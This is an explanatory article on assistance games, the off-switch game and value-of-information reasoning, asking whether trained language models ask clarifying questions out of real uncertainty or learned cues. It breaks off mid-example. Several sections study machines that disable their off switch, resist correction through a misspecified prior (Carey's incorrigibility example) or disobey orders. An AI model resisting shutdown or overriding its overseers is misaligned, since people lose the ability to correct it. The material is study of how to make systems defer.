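# Assistance games and whether trained language models ask because they are uncertain

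## Assistance games, language models and reinforcement learning: the basics

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. Suppose someone tells a software assistant, "Delete the old reports from the shared folder." "Old" could mean everything from before this year, or it could mean drafts that later versions have replaced, whatever their date. The assistant can guess and delete, ask which files the person means, or act on its best guess and let the person correct it afterwards. Correcting it afterwards works much less well if the files were permanently deleted than if they went to a recycle bin.

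In the theory of assistance games, a machine that is unsure of the goal and can learn it from the person does best by accepting correction and by asking whenever the answer is worth more than the trouble of giving it. Under certain conditions, the same reasoning extends to letting the person switch the machine off. These results describe an ideal agent, whereas the assistants people use are language models trained partly by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). Such a model might ask "Which files do you mean?" because it is unsure which of several goals the person has and the answer would help it choose (uncertainty-driven asking). Or it might ask because, during training, questions were rewarded when requests contained words like "old" (cue-driven asking). On familiar requests, nobody could tell the two apart from the outside. How far the theory's prediction applies to language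 models depends on which kind of asking their training produces.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. The game has two players, a person H and a machine R, and these parts:

- a set of states S, the possible conditions of the world;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the machine;
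- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible goals, one of which, θ, is the true one;
- a single reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which scores what the two players do and depends on θ;
- a prior P₀, the probability of each starting state and goal before play begins;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

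The game starts by drawing a state and a goal θ at random from the prior P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given what a player has seen, and an optimal pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward by itself gives the person an incentive to teach and the machine an incentive to learn. In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items, then the robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If θ is 0.52 and the person were working alone, she would make two paperclips (worth 1.04) rather than one of each (worth 1). But a robot that sees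 two paperclips and assumes she chose as if working alone learns only that θ is above 0.5. If all values were equally likely to begin with, its average estimate is now 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that θ is near the middle, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.04 on her own move and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

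In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone behave and infers the reward they are pursuing. The machine only observes, and the person acts as if it weren't in the room. Assistance games grew out of this method but drop both assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the machine weren't there is not, in general, part of an optimal pair of strategies for the person and the machine. They also wanted to allow for a robot that asks questions, such as what a button on the coffee machine is for, which a passive observer can't do.

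The other, older ancestor of assistance games is the model in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which Fern, Natarajan and their co-authors first published in 2007 and in full in 2014. The 2014 paper defines a "hidden-goal" decision problem in which the user picks a goal at the start of each episode, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but never the goal. One test case was a helper that predicted which folder a computer user was heading for and offered shortcuts. The model treats the user's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, so it can describe a machine that learns but not a person who chooses to teach. The 2016 formulation of assistance games made the person a player.

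Assistance games need very little change to cover language models. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues define the state as the outside world plus the conversation so far, and they count messages (requests, questions, answers and corrections) among the actions. The hidden goal θ is a description in ordinary language. The reward is the value of the final result under θ, minus penalties for the user's effort in reading questions and writing answers, and for the wrong actions the user has to put up with. The deletion request fits this formulation directly. In more mathematical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for games in which the two players meet repeatedly.

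### Fixing the person's policy

Two-player problems with private information are very hard to solve in general. A standard way to simplify this one is to assume a policy for the person, which gives the probability of each thing they might do or say for every goal and situation. The person then becomes part of the machine's environment, leaving a decision problem for one agent that cannot observe θ, which is part of the state. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which presents an assistant for a Minecraft construction game, calls this kind an assistance POMDP. The solution to an assistance POMDP is a best response, meaning the policy that earns the most reward alongside that model of a person.

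The machine can't see θ, but it can keep a probability for each possible θ, given everything it has observed. That distribution is its belief, written b(θ). After the person takes an action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(a | s, θ)

The assistant multiplies the old probability of each goal by the chance that a person with that goal would have done this, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the folder example, the two readings of "old" are equally likely at first. Then the assistant sees that the person has just sent a colleague a link to last year's final budget report. Suppose someone who wanted all of last year's files gone would do this one time in ten, and someone who wanted only the stale drafts gone would do it four times in ten. The products are 0.05 and 0.20, so the belief moves from 50–50 to 20–80 in favour of the drafts. A reply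 of "just the drafts" to a direct question would move it nearly all the way, because an answer is the same kind of evidence as any other action but usually much stronger.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief. The belief is, in the jargon, a sufficient statistic: once the machine has it, the rest of the history adds nothing to the decision. (They got there without fixing the person's policy. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who gives both players their instructions before the goal is revealed.)

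The "one time in ten" figure comes from the policy the person is assumed to follow. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) singles out this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games: what an action reveals depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done under other goals. Two paperclips rule out the middle values of θ if the person is teaching, but not if they are just making paperclips. A machine with the wrong model of the person can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still become confident of the wrong goal.

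Solving the simplified problem is still hard. Fern and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete even when actions have no random effects, so nobody expects to find a generally fast algorithm for it. They added that the proof relies on rather pathological cases, in which the user reveals almost nothing until it is too late. In ordinary conversation, the more pressing problem is that nobody can list every goal a person might have. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address this by having a language model propose a handful of candidate goals and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. Their assistant therefore has an explicit, if rough, belief about the user's goal because its designers built one in.

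### How a language model learns to reply

Developers don't build such a component into most language models. They train the models in several stages, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in detail.

The first stage is pretraining. A neural network is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each adjustment to its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) makes the token that came next in the text more probable. The resulting model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering a question. When Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it outputs George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

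The next stage is imitation. Developers collect example requests with good replies, written by people or other models, and train the network to predict the tokens of those replies. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million. If the example replies contain clarifying questions, the model learns to produce them in similar places.

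Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then replaces the fixed examples with scores. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the standard set-up, an episode consists of one prompt and one reply, with no further turns. This is poorly suited to clarifying questions, because most of a question's benefit comes in the next turn. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that pursuing highly rated single replies discourages such questions. Raters could still prefer a question without seeing what follows, so the strength of the effect depends on them.

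In the newest stage, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a program replaces the learned judge where it can check the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem or code that must pass tests. Tülu 3 used this method on roughly 10,000 prompts. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in 2025, this stage used about 147,000 hours of graphics-processor time, around 5% of what pretraining took. Lambert reports that the share has since grown at the leading companies. Those companies don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders mostly can't tell what reward, if any, a commercial assistant received for asking a question during training.

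### The update

Both kinds of reinforcement learning commonly rely on policy-gradient methods. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual estimate of the direction in which to move the weights:

g = Ê[ Â · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the text so far, a is the token the model produced next, and π(a | s) is the probability it gave to that token. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in weight space that raises the log of this probability fastest. (Reinforcement-learning papers usually write the weights as θ, which is unrelated to the hidden goal.) Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected, and Ê is an average over a batch of samples. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

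Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round. For language models, PPO normally uses a second large network to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces that network's estimate with a baseline, the average reward of a group of replies to the same prompt. GRPO then divides each reply's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

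Suppose GRPO trains a model on the folder request, with a simulated user who knows which files should go and answers if the model asks. The model makes eight attempts. In two it asks, gets an answer and deletes the right files. In the other six it guesses, and three of the guesses are right. With a reward of 1 for deleting the right files and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 0.625. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each failed one about −1.29. Under an outcome reward, every token the model wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the update strengthens the two questions and the three correct guesses equally. Asking gains on guessing only because some of the guesses failed. If all eight attempts had been guesses, the update would have contained no direct evidence about asking.

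### A belief that nobody writes in

In assistance game theory, the agent computes a belief about the goals and uses it to choose an action. None of the language model training stages described above includes a step that gives the model a probability distribution over goals or checks whether it has one. The updates use the text, the tokens and the reward.

A network may still learn to compute a belief because doing so increases its reward. Lawrence Chan describes an early case in *Post mortem ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, about a project he began in 2017. The simulated people in it were still learning their own preferences, so an explicit belief would have been a distribution over their distributions, which solvers at the time handled badly. Chan instead used PPO to train a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and left it to keep track of whatever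 it needed. He later ran a conventional POMDP solver for hours and confirmed that the network's policy was optimal in some of the environments. So reward alone can produce the behaviour of an agent that tracks a belief, at least in a toy choice problem with five simple kinds of simulated person. PPO worked much less well for Laidlaw and colleagues in their far larger Minecraft game.

Researchers disagree about how closely ordinary language-model training resembles an assistance game. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) treats RLHF as one algorithm for solving such games. Chan describes it as much cruder, with no person acting alongside the machine. Chan's description seems more useful for thinking about why models ask questions. Raters provide information about what people in general want, but they do so before the conversation starts. The model would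 still have to find out during the conversation which files a particular user wants deleted.

Even training that rewards finding out what the user wants can teach a network a shortcut. Suppose that in the training data every ambiguous request contains a word like "old", "recent" or "usual", and no clear request does. A network that tracks something like b(θ) and a network that asks only when a request contains one of those words can then earn the same reward. Unlike the first network, the second would ask needlessly when someone says "delete the old report" and the folder holds a single file, and would fail to ask when a request is wide open but has none of the words in it.

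## Why an agent unsure of the objective should ask and defer

A word like "old" in a request is only a rough sign that a question would help. In the theory of assistance games, whether to ask depends on the agent's beliefs about the goal and on how bad a wrong guess would be. The simplest model of how these two factors combine deals with switching the machine off, which is a more drastic kind of correction.

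A machine with almost any objective has a reason to keep people away from its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Other proposals include an agent that cannot learn that shutdown is possible and one that prefers to be off (listed in Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*). *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead uses uncertainty to give the machine a reason to leave the switch alone. The machine works for a person but doesn't know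 exactly what its plan is worth to her.

### The off-switch game

A robot R has one plan, whose value to the person H is a number U. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it, so U plays the part of the hidden goal θ. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can tell her what it intends to do and wait, and she then either lets it go ahead or presses the switch. Or it can switch itself off, which counts as 0. Both players receive the same payoff, as in every assistance game:

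| Robot's move | Person presses the switch | Person lets it go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The payoff depends on what the person does only in the top row, so waiting is the only move that lets her knowledge of U affect the outcome.

Write π(U) for the probability that she lets the plan go ahead when its value is U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, where the average runs over the robot's belief about U. Without waiting, the robot can get the better of E[U], from acting, and 0, from switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to wait as the difference:

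Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Wängberg and colleagues describe Δ as the difference in expected value between asking the person and not asking. They stress that the game covers any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, with or without a literal switch. For example, an agent might ask "Shall I delete these forty files?" and wait for a reply. Asking and deferring are the same act here, because the person's answer decides what happens.

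Suppose the person is rational in the narrow sense that she lets the plan go ahead if U is zero or more and presses the switch if U is negative. By Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper, Δ is then at least zero whatever the robot believes, so waiting is never worse than the best alternative. By the same theorem, if the robot's belief gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is the only best move.

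The proof needs two comparisons. Waiting and acting at once lead to different results only when the plan is harmful, because then the person stops it and the payoff is 0 instead of a loss. So the advantage of waiting over acting is the average loss avoided, E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0). Waiting and switching off lead to different results only when the plan is good, because then the person lets it happen. The advantage there is the average gain secured, E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0). Since Δ measures waiting against whichever alternative is better, it equals the smaller of these two advantages:

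Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

Neither quantity can be negative, and both are positive if U might have either sign.

Even if the robot is 99% sure its plan is good, waiting is slightly better than acting immediately, because a rational person will stop the plan in the 1% of cases where it is bad and allow it in the rest.

A robot that is completely certain of the plan's value gains nothing by waiting. By Corollary 1, if the robot puts all its probability on a single value of U, waiting is optimal if and only if the person is rational. Suppose the robot is sure the plan is worth 10. If the person is certain to allow it, waiting and acting both yield 10, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. If there is a one in a hundred chance that she presses the switch by mistake, waiting yields 9.9, so disabling the switch is better. A conventional agent, which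 takes its reward function as given, is in much the same position.

(Even a robot that knew the person's preferences perfectly might need an off switch, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote. She may know some fact about the world that it doesn't, and so see that a sensible-looking plan would end in disaster.)

### A worked example

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. In the folder example, the assistant might be 70% sure that the person wants the files on its list deleted, and deleting the wrong files would do twice as much harm as deleting the right ones would do good.

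- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a rational person is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

So Δ = 7 − 1 = 6. The shortcut from the proof gives the same answer, because the average loss avoided is 0.3 × 20 = 6, the average gain secured is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and Δ is the smaller of the two. The assistant should therefore ask if asking lowers the expected payoff by less than 6. An assistant that cannot ask should delete the files, since 1 is better than 0, but it would be wrong three times in ten.

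The same payoffs give a different Δ for each degree of confidence:

| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait | Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The robot's incentive to ask is greatest when the plan has a two in three chance of being good. Because a mistake does twice as much harm as a success does good, acting and doing nothing are equally attractive at that point. The robot is least sure whether the plan is good at one in two, but its incentive to ask is weaker there. If a question causes the person 1 unit of trouble, the robot should ask whenever its confidence is between 10% and 95%. Above that range it should go ahead without asking, and below it the plan is so likely to be bad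 that the robot should drop it without troubling her.

For a bell-shaped belief about U, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the incentive to wait grows with the spread of the belief and shrinks as its mean moves away from zero. With a rational person, Δ is about 0.4 standard deviations when the mean is zero and about 0.08 when the mean is one standard deviation away. More uncertainty always means more reason to ask only for beliefs of this shape. If a plan is equally likely to be worth +5 or +500, for example, the robot is very unsure of its value, but Δ is zero because the person would let it go ahead in both cases.

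### The value of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to the standard theorem in decision theory that the expected value of free information is never negative. In their game, the information is whether U is above or below zero, and the person supplies it by pressing the switch or leaving it alone. The theorem covers questions with any number of possible answers and agents with any number of actions.

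Let U(a, θ) be the reward for taking action a when the true goal is θ. The best an agent can expect while its belief is b is

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(a, θ)

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Now the agent asks a question. Each possible answer x would lead it, by Bayes' rule, to a new belief bₓ. The value of information is the average of V(bₓ) over the answers the agent expects, minus V(b).

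*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017), which is about the reproductive value of information to organisms, contains a short proof that this difference can't be negative. An agent that ignores the answer and takes the action that looked best beforehand has an expected reward of V(b), because its possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average to its old one. (If the agent expected an answer to make it more confident on average, it should already be more confident.) An agent that instead picks the best action for each answer expects to do at least as well whatever the answer is, so its average expected reward is at least V(b).

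The theorem also has a geometric form. For any fixed action, expected reward is a linear function of the belief. With only two possible goals, its graph against the probability of one of them is a straight line. The agent takes whichever action is best, so V follows the highest line at every point. A function made this way is convex: it can bend upwards but never downwards. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives the theorem from this property, using the supremum in place of the maximum so that the result also covers agents with infinitely many actions. In symbols,

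E[V(bₓ)] ≥ V(E[bₓ]) = V(b)

The inequality (Jensen's) holds for every convex function, and the equality is the fact that the new beliefs average back to the old one.

In the worked example, V(p) = max(30p − 20, 0), where p is the probability that the plan is good. V is 0 until p reaches two thirds, then rises to 10 at p = 1. At p = 0.7, V is 1. A truthful "yes" would raise p to 1, where V is 10, and a truthful "no" would lower it to 0, where V is 0. Since "yes" has probability 0.7, the average V after the answer is 7, which is the height at p = 0.7 of a straight line joining the two ends of the graph. The gap between that line and the graph at p = 0.7 is 6, the same as Δ.

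A less informative answer is worth less. Suppose a vaguer question would leave the assistant either 90% or 50% sure of its plan, with equal probability. V is 7 at the first belief and 0 at the second, so the average is 3.5 and the question is worth 2.5. If the answer would instead leave it either 72% or 68% sure, the values are 1.6 and 0.4, which average 1, and the question is worth nothing. The answer would change the assistant's belief, but both new beliefs are above two thirds, so the assistant would delete the files anyway. A question has positive value only if some answer to it would change what the agent does. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) uses the same geometry to give a necessary and sufficient condition for positive value in general. It also studies agents that are about to learn almost nothing, for whom the first small amount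 of information may be worthless or extremely valuable. In the example, a very slight hint is worthless at 70% confidence, where acting is already the better choice, but worth something at exactly two thirds, where both choices are equally good and any hint would make one better.

All this assumes that information is free. If asking costs c, in the same units as the reward, the agent should ask if and only if

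E[V(bₓ)] − V(b) > c

If asking carries a penalty, it is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as not asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built their language-model assistant to weigh the benefit of each question against this penalty. To evaluate a question, the system draws a goal from its current belief, has a language model answer as a user with that goal, updates the belief, and estimates how well it could then act. It repeats this for other goals and answers, averages the results and subtracts the penalty. It asks if the total is higher than the estimated value of acting now. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the estimated value of acting now includes what the assistant would learn from a correction, so a question has to be more useful to be worth asking.

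Their system chooses among a limited number of actions suggested by a language model, so the theorem needs an extra condition. They show that asking a question that carries no penalty is never worse than acting at once, as long as the assistant considers enough candidate actions. Asking helps little if the assistant learns exactly what the person wants but the language model then suggests no suitable action.

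### Uncertainty that makes no difference

It is tempting to think that uncertainty about the goal is enough by itself to make a machine cautious. In an ordinary Markov decision process (a sequence of decisions in which the agent can see the full state of the world), uncertainty about the reward function has no effect at all on the best behaviour if the agent can't learn more about it. Expected reward is linear in the belief. If the belief b never changes, the agent can replace the whole range of possible reward functions with their average,

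R̄(s, a) = Σ b(θ) · R(s, a; θ)

and every policy will have the same expected total as before. The policy that was best is still best. An assistant that gives its plan a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20, and that can never find out which, should behave exactly like one that is certain the plan is worth 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this fact well known. They start from the observation that an off switch violates the main assumption behind it, because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence about the reward. An agent that doesn't treat that decision as evidence is likely to have a reason either to protect itself or to switch itself off.

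The robot's incentive to defer also depends on a link between what the person does and what the plan is worth. Suppose the robot treats her as a random process that lets the plan proceed with a fixed probability q, whatever its value. Waiting is then worth q · E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U] and so can't beat the better of the two. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.5 in the worked example, while acting at once is worth 1. The robot has no more reason to wait for such a person than to leave itself exposed to lightning, which can also switch it off.

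### What to ask, and what to do in the meantime

The off-switch game has one plan and one decision. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and nine co-authors, looks at longer tasks and compares two designs. In reward learning, one module estimates what the person wants and passes that estimate, which may still be uncertain, to another module that acts on it. In assistance, a single agent does both, so asking a question is one of the actions it can plan. The paper aimed to explain why the models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were so attractive. Shah, who later explained the paper on the podcast TalkRL, was clear that he hadn't invented assistance.

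His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. A reward learner has to finish learning before it starts acting, so it must either guess a filling or do nothing. The assistive robot notices that the crust is the same for all three pies. It makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and adds it. Its plan depends on an answer it expects to get later.

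Shah's next example concerns which questions to ask. A household robot that uses reward learning starts by asking what time its owner likes to have dinner. Later it asks what colour she would paint the house and where she would want to hide if aliens arrived. All of these questions bear on her goals, but the answers to the last two will probably never matter. The learning module can't account for this because it has no information about what the acting module is likely to do. An assistive agent can postpone such questions until their answers are likely to matter. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which is about machines that advise imperfect decision-makers, cites Shah's work for the same advantage, that the assistant reduces its uncertainty where that uncertainty affects its own decisions.

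Many real systems are designed to choose questions much as the robot with the Martian question does. A common method is to choose by expected information gain, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that this measure does not account for the task. Suppose the assistant in the folder example has its 80–20 belief in favour of the stale drafts and is completely unsure whether the person prefers her files sorted by name or by date. A question about sorting would yield 1 bit of information, while a question about the drafts would yield only about 0.72 bits. An assistant that maximizes information gain would therefore ask about sorting, even though nobody has asked it to sort anything, and would still not know which files to delete.

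A robot can also learn without asking questions. In Shah's third example, it sees its owner collecting the ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could do this only on a later occasion, after watching her make the whole pie. The ability to learn this way is a strength of assistance, but it complicates the case for deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's use of the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If there were other sources, a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

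An agent that expects to learn more also has a reason to keep its options open. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies assistance games in which the agent learns nothing about the reward function until the person reveals all of it after some delay. The best policy trades off the reward the agent expects before then against its ability to pursue many different goals afterward. Suppose two goals are equally likely. Finishing the job now to suit one of them is worth 10 if that goal is the true one and 0 if it isn't, or 5 on average. Leaving the job half finished lets the agent get 9 under either goal, provided it learns which one is right. If it will learn this, it should leave the job half finished. If it won't, it will have to guess, which makes the half-finished job worth only 4.5 on average, so it should finish now. Putting the old reports in a recycle bin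 makes sense for the same reason, because the person may still object.

These examples describe how an assistive agent behaves, which Shah separates from how developers train it. He said on TalkRL that training on human feedback could produce a system that behaves like either a reward learner or an assistant.

### The premises

The argument for asking and deferring needs five things to be true:

1. The reward is the person's true goal. In the off-switch game, the robot's payoff is the value of the plan to her. A machine that maximized something else, such as the number of files deleted, would have no reason to care whether she objected.

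2. The agent's prior includes that goal. Under Bayes' rule, a goal that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the person says. Russell (2020), in *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, which covers the work of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, calls the off-switch result a partial solution for a related reason: a machine with a badly specified prior can become wrongly certain of what people want and resist shutdown.

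3. The person's answers carry information about the goal. They needn't be perfect, but they have to depend on what she wants, as a coin toss does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which had better not show its passenger a big red off switch.

4. Asking is cheap enough. In the worked example, the cost has to be below 6. It includes the person's time and attention as well as any harm from delay, and the agent should compare asking with other ways of finding out.

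5. The agent maximizes expected reward. It has to choose as well as its belief allows, both in deciding whether to ask and in using the answer. Shah and his co-authors assumed an optimal agent from the start. As he explained on the podcast, they wanted to know whether optimal behaviour in an assistance game is what people would want from a machine, and they set aside the question of how to build a machine that behaves that way.

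## When an uncertain agent should act without asking

In the worked example, the assistant was 70% sure that deleting the files was right, and the person it asked always gave the correct answer. Real people misread questions, answer in a hurry and click "OK" out of habit. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad. A good plan now goes ahead with probability 1 − ε and a bad one slips through with probability ε, so waiting is worth

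0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε

Acting at once is still worth 1. Waiting is better if ε is below 6/13 (about 0.46), so the assistant should ask even someone who gets it wrong two times in five.

The answer changes if the assistant is 99% sure. Acting is then worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1ε, so an error rate of about 2% is enough to make acting alone the better choice. Almost every mistake she could make at that point would consist of stopping something she wants. The same calculation for other degrees of confidence gives:

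| Chance that the plan is good | Best choice without asking | Asking is better if she errs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Drop the plan | 5% of the time |
| 0.5 | Drop the plan | 33% |
| 0.667 | Either | 50% |
| 0.7 | Act | 46% |
| 0.95 | Act | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | Act | 2% |
| 0.999 | Act | 0.2% |

When the agent is two-thirds confident that the action is right, acting and doing nothing are equally good, so anyone who answers correctly more than half the time is worth asking. These limits on the person's error rate assume that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If a question reduces it by 1 unit, the limit at 70% confidence falls from 46% to 38%.

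### Which mistakes matter

People don't make all mistakes equally often. They are more likely to get a decision wrong when little depends on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" person, who lets a plan of value U go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic she is. At β = 0 she is perfectly rational, and as β grows she approaches a coin toss. With β = 10, she would stop a plan worth 10 about 27% of the time but allow one worth −20 only about 12% of the time. Waiting for her in the worked example is worth about 4.4, which is well below 7 but still better than 1.

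For a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they found that the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the plan's value, and this gain grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would lose on average if she overruled it at random. For the toddler in the self-driving car, the loss exceeds the gain, because the car is nearly certain of its plan and the toddler's choices would have little to do with how good the plan is.

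Wängberg and colleagues showed that the robot's choice doesn't depend on either the bell shape or this particular pattern of errors. Five numbers settle it for any belief: the chance that the plan is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the person's reliability in each of the two cases. Separating the two kinds of error is useful. Let s be the chance that she stops a good plan and m the chance that she misses a bad one. In the worked example, waiting is worth 7(1 − s) − 6m, so it beats acting when

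6(1 − m) > 7s

A user who approves nine bad plans in ten is still worth asking if she never stops a good one. When the assistant is 99% confident that its plan is good, asking is worthwhile only if 0.2(1 − m) > 9.9s, where m is the share of bad plans the user approves and s is the share of good plans she stops. A user who catches every bad plan but also stops 3% of the good ones does not meet this condition. A confident assistant therefore loses more by asking an overcautious user than by asking a careless one who approves everything.

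Wängberg and colleagues describe a person who errs as a rational person who wants the opposite of what is good for her, so that their game fits standard theory. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, and object that the robot in that game never learns anything about her preferences. In their own version, she first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses these to estimate her preferences, then carries out a new proposal, leaves things as they are or lets her decide. Her choices include random noise, so she often gets close comparisons wrong.

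The main results of the off-switch game still hold. When sending a message reduces the payoff, a robot that is certain of the human's tastes should never defer, even if she is perfectly rational, because her answer would tell it nothing new. Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot received 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred, while robots that kept a measure of their uncertainty did. How precisely they calculated that uncertainty made fairly little difference.

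*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two machines that can each act or ask a person what to do. If neither machine's best action depends on the other's, they ask more often as the person becomes more reliable, as one would expect. But if they are unsure whether they are in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each machine's best move depends on what the other does, then under some conditions a machine asks more often as the person becomes less reliable. So the rate of asking alone is a poor guide to how much a machine trusts the person, at least when other machines are involved.

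### Orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that gets an order from a person at every step and either follows it or does something else. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, but every order is evidence about it. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that estimates what she wants from her past orders and acts on that estimate will do better on average than one that follows each order literally, though it must sometimes disobey to do so.

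In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person giving them. Disobedience helped more in the long run when the person was more erratic, because she made more mistakes for the robot to correct, but the benefit took longer to appear because her orders were less informative. The robot's early behaviour therefore matters. A robot that adopts whichever goal makes the orders so far most likely is at least as obedient to the first order as any other robot of this kind. It follows that order whenever some possible goal would make it the best choice, which Milli and colleagues regard as giving the person the benefit of the doubt.

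All of this assumes that the robot's model of her is right. They thought a robot's model of something as complicated as human preferences would almost certainly be wrong somewhere, and warned that "the autonomy advantage can easily become the rebellion regret."

### Goals missing from the model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of how badly this can go. (CIRL, for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the machine calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

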